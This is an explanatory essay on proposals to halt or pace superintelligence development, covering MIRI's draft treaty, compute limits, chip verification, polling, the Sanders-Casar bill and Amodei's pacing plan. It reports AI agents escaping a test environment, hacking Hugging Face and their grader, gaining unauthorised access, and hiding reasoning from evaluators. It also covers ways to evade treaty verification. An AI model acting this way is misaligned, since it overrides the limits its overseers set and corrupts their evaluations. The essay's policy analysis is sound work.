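Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. In *Irretrievability, or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) compares superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can repair by hand after launch. In 1982 NASA sent new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect an ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the lander's antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Engineers had designed the lander so that they could correct mistakes remotely, but this mistake cut the link they needed to do so. Developers who planned to retrain a misaligned superintelligence would likewise lose their means of correcting it if it was able to stop them.

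Experiments on weaker systems can't fully remove this danger. Researchers can safely test only AI that would fail if it tried to take over, but they need to know how a system behaves when it could succeed. Yudkowsky gives the example that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether to trust them with a billion.

Other alignment researchers think Yudkowsky underrates what people can learn beforehand. Paul Christiano expects experiments to give plenty of feedback about which methods work. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study the problem. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied the value of experiments and doubts only that researchers will learn enough from them.

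This disagreement is about degree, and the history of space probes can't settle it. Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France had one chance to defend itself and failed, but Germany also had one chance, and its plan worked. Having only one attempt makes failure more serious, but it doesn't show how likely failure is.

Building one generation of AI safely wouldn't end the danger either. If every new generation carried an independent 2% chance of irreversible failure, the chance of at least one failure in 20 generations would be 33%. Developers would have to keep reducing the risk as their systems grew stronger.

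### What developers say about alignment in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence and set up a team to find one. It disbanded the team ten months later. Developers today have more methods and more evidence, but they express more worry than they did then.

Amodei warned in September that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and no better aligned. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He said Anthropic had seen similar but less serious incidents. A month earlier, the company had raised its assessment of the risk from its own models going astray from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

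Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Frontier models can increasingly recognise a test and limit what their written reasoning reveals, so good behaviour under testing is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge how dangerous a model will become. They also argue, as quoted by Common Dreams (2026), that approving models one at a time could let companies carry on dangerously with official approval.

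Some staff at AI laboratories are more pessimistic than their employers. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, citing a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* identifies the researcher as Jacob Coxon and credits the resignation with making safety concerns mainstream.

Amodei still believes that developers who make the right choices can reduce the risks to a very low level, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts his belief more than he argues for it. The evidence from 2026 supports a narrower claim than MIRI's, that developers can't yet demonstrate that their strongest models are safe. It doesn't establish that control is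 impossible. Many supporters of a halt consider the lack of a demonstration reason enough to stop.

### Why a developer would not stop alone

Competition discourages any one company from slowing down first. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its own rules in 2025, saying it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

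The same problem exists between countries. The campaign page *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that a ban in one country would achieve little because developers elsewhere would continue until one of them succeeded. A halt in the United States alone might achieve slightly more than the page suggests, since Chinese companies would have fewer American models to copy, but it would not remove the danger.

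### Four versions of the demand

| | What would stop | For how long | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All the leading developers, with governments stepping in if they refused |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Work towards superintelligence | As long as methods and understanding resemble today's | The major powers, by treaty |
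| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| MIRI's plan, 2025 and 2026 | Nothing at first, then frontier development | Until researchers can solve the safety problems, possibly decades | The whole world eventually |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to spend a six-month pause writing shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. Systems that followed the rules would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that a limit on training compute could define which systems counted as "more powerful", and that other AI research could continue. The leading laboratories did not pause.

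Even people who feared AI thought a six-month pause was too short. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later in 2023 whose organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most participants thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big models. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, so developers could make one large jump when the pause ended instead of several small ones, a problem called *compute overhang*.

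Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made a much larger demand in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. LessWrong's *IABIED* quotes the book's main thesis, that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The book's campaign plans a march for an international treaty once 100,000 people have pledged to join.

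The statement of October 2025 leaves more room for disagreement. Its signatories needn't think that extinction is likely, only that scientists and the public should be convinced first. They include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, says AI tools for specific problems in areas like health and energy should continue. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook and signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. In practice it would work as a moratorium, since nobody can meet its conditions today. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists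 agreed, or how much public support would be enough.

In its *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's agenda, MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch" for AI development now, before deciding whether to use it, because the work could take years and even people who doubt the danger may want the option. Governments would track the relevant chips, confine advanced work to monitored sites and settle who can order a shutdown. An AI disaster might then persuade them to agree on a short pause, during which they could negotiate a long moratorium. MIRI would prefer them not to wait for a disaster, since the fatal one might come without warning.

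An off switch has some support inside the industry. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, quotes the passage and remarks that a pause would also suit a company with billions coming in. But an off switch only helps if someone uses it in time, and agreeing to build one postpones the hardest political decision, which is whether to use it.

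### Is the danger too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can calculate the probability of an event with no precedent. Other critics think no evidence could disprove the pessimists' case. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* among the responses to Yudkowsky and Soares. The complaint has some merit. If a badly behaved model shows that alignment is failing, and a well-behaved one may only be pretending, then no behaviour by today's models counts as evidence that alignment is working.

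MIRI replies that not knowing exactly how a superintelligence would act doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. Supporters of a halt also don't need to accept MIRI's figure. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested telling governments there is a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, though he has also said the real risk is above 50%. These numbers are personal judgements and differ widely. Still, regulators don't normally wait for proof of harm before asking a manufacturer to show that a dangerous product is safe. Russell's defence of the statement rests on the same principle.

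AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell made a different criticism, that the 2023 letter ignored harms AI was already causing. The Future of Life Institute answered that people could work on both present and future harms. But a halt on stronger models would do little about discrimination or fraud involving existing ones, so it couldn't replace ordinary regulation.

### Would a halt deprive safety researchers of evidence?

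Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares trying to make them safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong.

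That objection is stronger against the 2023 letter than against a halt today. Researchers could keep studying existing models, and businesses could keep using them. If those models are as informative as Amodei says, researchers now have plenty to do during a pause.

The objection is harder to answer for a long moratorium. MIRI itself says that many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in weaker systems, and that the real test of a theory for controlling one is to build one. If so, researchers might learn most of what they can from today's models and still not know whether the next step was safe. A halt would give them time to develop a better theory, but they would still have to build a superintelligence to test it.

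### Would cheats benefit?

Amodei still opposes a halt because AI's benefits are great, because he thinks developers can build it safely, and because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Much of the 2023 debate concerned a similar fear, that the most careful companies and countries would obey a pause while others used it to catch up. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. That answer would be less reassuring now, because a six-month pause by American companies alone could use up most of a seven-month lead.

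Current proposals call for a joint halt, so they depend on catching violators. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that studied the question, argues that a global pause on frontier training could last a decade or more. To go much beyond today's best models, a violator would have to hide the purpose of hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The group proposes that factories switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run approved ones. This would also limit the compute overhang, because developers wouldn't have a stock of better training chips when the pause ended.

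MIRI warns that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too, but this would deter only a government that believed it. A leader who shared Amodei's confidence in alignment would still be tempted to build one.

### Could the enforcers become tyrants?

A halt would give some authority the power to track chips and inspect data centres everywhere. MIRI would also restrict the publication of methods that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. These measures would limit scientific freedom even if nobody abused them.

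MIRI answers that any safe route to advanced AI would have to leave fewer people in control of it. It thinks a halt is most likely to lead to permanent tyranny if one country has already gained a decisive lead, and calls the risk "relatively low" if many countries build the off switch together. In their 2025 report, Barnett and Scher were a little less confident, rating a halt's risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. They gave light regulation and the threat of sabotage the same rating, and rated the risk of a national project as high. By these ratings, the risk of tyranny is a reason to prefer a halt to a national project, but not to light regulation.

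### Would a temporary halt become permanent?

The 2023 letter gave human cloning and inherited genetic changes as examples of technologies that society had paused. Many countries still forbid both, so the examples also support the fear that a pause on AI would never end. A better precedent from the Future of Life Institute is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed on rules that let the research resume. They could restart with low-risk experiments and see what happened, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody can safely try out a superintelligence.

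Requiring scientific consensus to lift a moratorium could also let a determined minority prolong it for years, which would delay any benefits from stronger AI. Supporters reply that people would keep today's AI and could still develop narrow systems for medicine and science. Some accept a permanent end to the search for superintelligence, as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar do in the ban they have proposed to Congress.

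### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but how many seem to want a halt depends on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The other recent results come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The Future of Life Institute published its own poll with the 2025 statement.

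| Poll | People surveyed | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Americans | Whether superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% said it should |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Whether to slow AI development or stop it | They favoured slowing it but not stopping it |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% said too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
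| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Americans on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said it was high |
| Poll reported by Mousicos, October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half were opposed |

The two 64% figures measure different things. Someone who wants more safety testing and someone who wants a total ban can both say that AI is developing too fast. The institute's question comes closer to measuring support for a halt, but its condition is easy to accept. People can give the same answer whether they expect scientists to agree next year or never. When CBS News distinguished slowing from stopping, the public preferred slowing, which is closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's.

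Advocates sometimes overstate their evidence. Max Tegmark said the Future of Life Institute's poll showed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5% supported the current lack of regulation, so the other 95% would include anyone who wanted ordinary safety rules but was happy for development to continue.

Support for restraint crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only around half said the same about competing with China.

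## What a halt would require and how it would be checked

Governments that signed a treaty to halt superintelligence would have to decide which training runs to ban and who would detect violations. MIRI has written a draft treaty as a starting point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. In November 2025 they thought the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

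### What would be illegal

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft sets its limits by the total for each training run:

- *Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP* (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), training is illegal.
- *From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP*, a developer must show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list.
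- *Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP*, anyone may train a model without permission.

People could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, which is over the main limit, so nobody could legally train another model with that much compute.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They propose limiting training FLOP instead, because a developer can calculate it in advance. They set the limit low because they don't know how much training would produce a dangerous system.

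Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. This rule fits the training limits. At low precision an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a good training run uses perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them would reach the illegal level in

10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

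or two years. Larger clusters get there much sooner:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

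The targets come from an appendix and are not forecasts. They don't quite match the treaty itself, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

Limiting computing power wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with it. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training a model across scattered sites. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

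Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The closest precedent they cite is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether that law is constitutional remains unsettled. Deciding what to restrict would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a technique that improves a drug-discovery model may also improve a general-purpose one.

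### Who would have to join

Scher and colleagues think that even if the United States and China both stopped, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years unless someone enforced the halt there too. Under the draft, the two countries would therefore be in charge and would try to bring in all the others. Members could keep buying AI chips and, with approval, the equipment to make them. They would normally refuse to sell either to outsiders, which gives any country that wants data centres a reason to join.

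Taiwan complicates a halt because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. It doesn't belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The Council would act only by consensus, and either of the two could overrule the technical body that runs the inspections. Neither would be likely to sign a treaty that let the other outvote it. But the Council would also have to approve every surprise inspection of a suspected site, so if either country cheated, it could block such inspections on its own territory.

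### How governments would check

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and monitoring how people use them. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

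Sales records help less with chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Smuggled chips are a particular problem, and Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

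Inspectors would have continuous access to registered data centres. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's description of it. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so the chips could still run models for customers but couldn't easily train a large one. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

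All of this works only at sites inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking that new data centres don't have hidden rooms for extra chips. Foreign inspectors might also get less access to military and intelligence sites, where a government would be most likely to cheat.

Inspection has become harder over the past year. The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Now AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. A data centre could run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers and advance the frontier without training a large model. To prevent that, inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do. Scher and colleagues foresaw the problem and warned that checking might become impossible if governments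 waited too long.

Satellites can find large undeclared sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which should be conspicuous on a public grid. A government could avoid the grid by generating the power itself, as the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much. It could also put the chips in a building that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters.

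In principle, a lock built into a chip could reveal the chip's location, or disable it unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Today's chips have some security features, but probably none that would defeat a determined government. An owner can also refuse a software update that adds tracking. Scher and colleagues expect good locks to take two to five more years to develop. They think engineers could then fit them to existing chips in a year or two, but only if the engineers knew where those chips were.

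A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might report it. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting violations. Governments would also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked. This looks manageable because the leading companies together employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and probably a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

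Informers matter most when a developer spreads its training over many small sites. Satellites may miss them all, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a very scattered network would probably involve many accomplices. Informers are much less likely to expose a few loyal researchers testing a new method on ordinary computers.

### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. That is enough for a very large secret project, though most of these chips are probably scattered among small and legitimate buyers.

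*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could carry out training runs underwater and might escape notice completely once it was working. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater. Governments would also have a good chance of spotting the construction if they used satellites to watch shipyards and cable-laying ships.

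Estimates of how long it would take to find a hidden site are vaguer. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, and they doubt that big secret ones exist yet. A site designed to be hidden could take much longer to find.

The importance of that delay depends on the size of the project. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 hidden chips would break the legal limit in 28 hours, but they would need more than three years for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the limit. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about four months. A million chips could finish it in 12 days, but they would draw about 1,300 megawatts, far more than a ship's reactor can supply. The most worrying size is therefore around 100,000 chips, which a determined state might hide and which could produce a powerful model within months.

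Using several detection methods improves the odds of catching a hidden project. If five methods each had an independent 40% chance of noticing a project within a year, about 8% of projects would escape them all. The true share is probably higher because the methods aren't fully independent, since a government that hides a site from satellites will also choose its staff carefully.

### What would follow a breach

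A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the suspect would have 24 hours to open the site. If a violation were proven, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

The draft authorises members, as a last resort, to launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. A member could do this on its own if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was over, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

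This resembles the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour, but the treaty would improve on it by defining the forbidden activities in advance, and inspectors could supply evidence. But the Council can't act against the United States or China without that country's agreement. If one of them cheated, the other would have to tolerate it or attack a nuclear power, and it would be unwise to rely on the attacked country's earlier promise not to strike back.

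### A limit that loosens every year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, which makes a fixed limit on FLOP less strict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a training run at the legal limit would therefore be as powerful as one of

10<sup>24</sup> × 3<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP

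with the methods available when the treaty began. A ban on research should slow this down, but even at half the pace the change adds up:

| Years since the treaty began | Effective limit if progress continues | Effective limit at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 times the original | 3 times |
| 4 | 81 times | 9 times |
| 10 | about 59,000 times | 243 times |

The 16-chip rule has the same weakness. After three years of progress at the full rate, a single chip could do the work of 27. To keep the rule equally strict, governments would have to register individual chips by then, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

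Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. For such emergencies, the draft lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to agree to keep them in place. This works only if the technical body learns of the discovery, and people who made it illegally would have good reason to hide it.

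### Chips waiting for the halt to end

The draft lets factories go on making AI chips so that people can keep using existing models. The accumulated chips would add to the compute overhang at the end of the halt. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year during a five-year halt, developers would finish with 32 times as much as they had at the start. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the methods would be 243 times as efficient by the end, and the first big training run after the halt could be nearly 8,000 times as powerful as the last one before it. Developers would have skipped the models in between, which might have shown them what was going wrong.

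Neither growth rate is likely to continue under the treaty, which restricts research on chips and training and lets the Council cap chip production at about the level needed to replace old chips. If the total number of chips stayed constant and training methods improved at half the usual pace, the jump would be about 16-fold. Governments could reduce the danger further by raising the legal limit in small steps, so that nobody could use all the chips at once.

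A large stock of chips also makes it easy to break the treaty openly. A government that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the legal limit in three hours. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues considered this but rejected it because people would lose the AI services they already use.

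### How it would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build advanced AI. The halt is therefore a moratorium, but the United States or China could prolong it alone because the Council can change the treaty only by consensus.

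A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

### Lessons from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Arms-control treaties have survived a good deal of cheating, but Scher and colleagues think an AI treaty couldn't, because it would fail if even one violation produced a superintelligence.

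The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. But North Korea withdrew from the treaty, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite United Nations sanctions. This shows that a treaty must settle in advance what happens to dangerous equipment when a member leaves. MIRI's draft would require a departing country to give up its chips, but a government determined to leave may refuse. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

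The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows why a ban needs inspections. It has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. A biological laboratory can look innocent from outside, and so can an office where a few people are working on a better way to train AI. If nobody can check a ban on AI research, it will mostly restrain the countries that meant to obey it.

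The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Any member can request an inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's governing council vote to stop it. An AI treaty should likewise prevent a suspected country from vetoing its own inspection. MIRI's draft adopts the inspections but not this safeguard, perhaps because Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept it.

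### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The United States could also ban superintelligence with an ordinary law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) announced such a bill on 3 September 2026, and Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

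Sanders and Casar have narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. That might have covered models already on sale. According to the press release in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill as introduced covers AI that *exceeds* human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The new wording could still apply to AI that is only slightly better than people.

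The bill also bans what it calls superintelligence precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and one that involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use inside their own company.

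An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that people already use. The evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which warns that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". A defence lawyer could reply that no model yet automates the whole process of AI research, but that argument wouldn't apply to the hacking trait. The sponsors want to stop the most advanced work, so they may intend the ban to cover some current systems. But banning possession goes further than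 pausing development. It could make criminals of people who merely kept a copy of an existing model, which MIRI's much more ambitious treaty would let them keep using.

The treaty's limit on FLOP becomes less strict as training methods improve, while the bill's ban on particular abilities does not. But a developer can calculate the FLOP for a training run before starting it, and may not discover what a model can do until it has been trained. Under the bill, the developer might learn only after training that it had committed a crime, and a jury would have to decide whether training the model had been reckless. Congress could avoid some of this by using a FLOP limit to decide which training runs need permission and tests of ability to decide which finished models may stay in use.

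The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass the present Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in early January if it doesn't. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone should be a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican support. The drafters of that narrower bill would have to decide when AI that helps researchers becomes AI that improves itself. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

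## Slowing development without stopping it

Amodei's alternative to a halt is pacing. In his September essay, he explains that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can switch the engine off (quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

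Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more AI, drives rapid AI development. Most supporters of pacing want better chatbots, medicine and science to keep arriving, so their proposals focus on how developers use AI in this way.

### Why support grew in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development, loosely modelled on arms control agreements for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to join and show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the company meant it.

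In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier AI development. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

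The employees wanted a way to slow AI development to be put in place, but they weren't asking for a slowdown yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks this distinction is why so many could sign, since they disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis. The letter is therefore strong evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but weak evidence that they would support any particular limit on the pace of development.

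A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they also tried to hack the program grading their work.

Other developers have had similar trouble. Freedom Bunker reports that in late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic has also told investors that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. His other reason for pacing development is the acceleration of AI research, which METR later measured at Anthropic.

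### From a voluntary plan to a proposed law

Amodei's plan of 12 September has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Some bank supervisors work inside banks similarly. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's, as far as they could verify compliance, and would keep their controls on chip exports.

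Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors. Amodei considers that step the key to verification, because a promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders cannot see whether the company is keeping it.

By 30 November he had concluded that only a law could make every company comply. Amodei outlined five principles for one:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would disclose serious incidents.
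2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks, and for the risk of losing control.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* The first step of the September plan would become compulsory.
4. *A speed limit.* A new frontier model could not help to build more capable successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* A company whose models reached a set level of capability could not go further until its safety and security measures had caught up.

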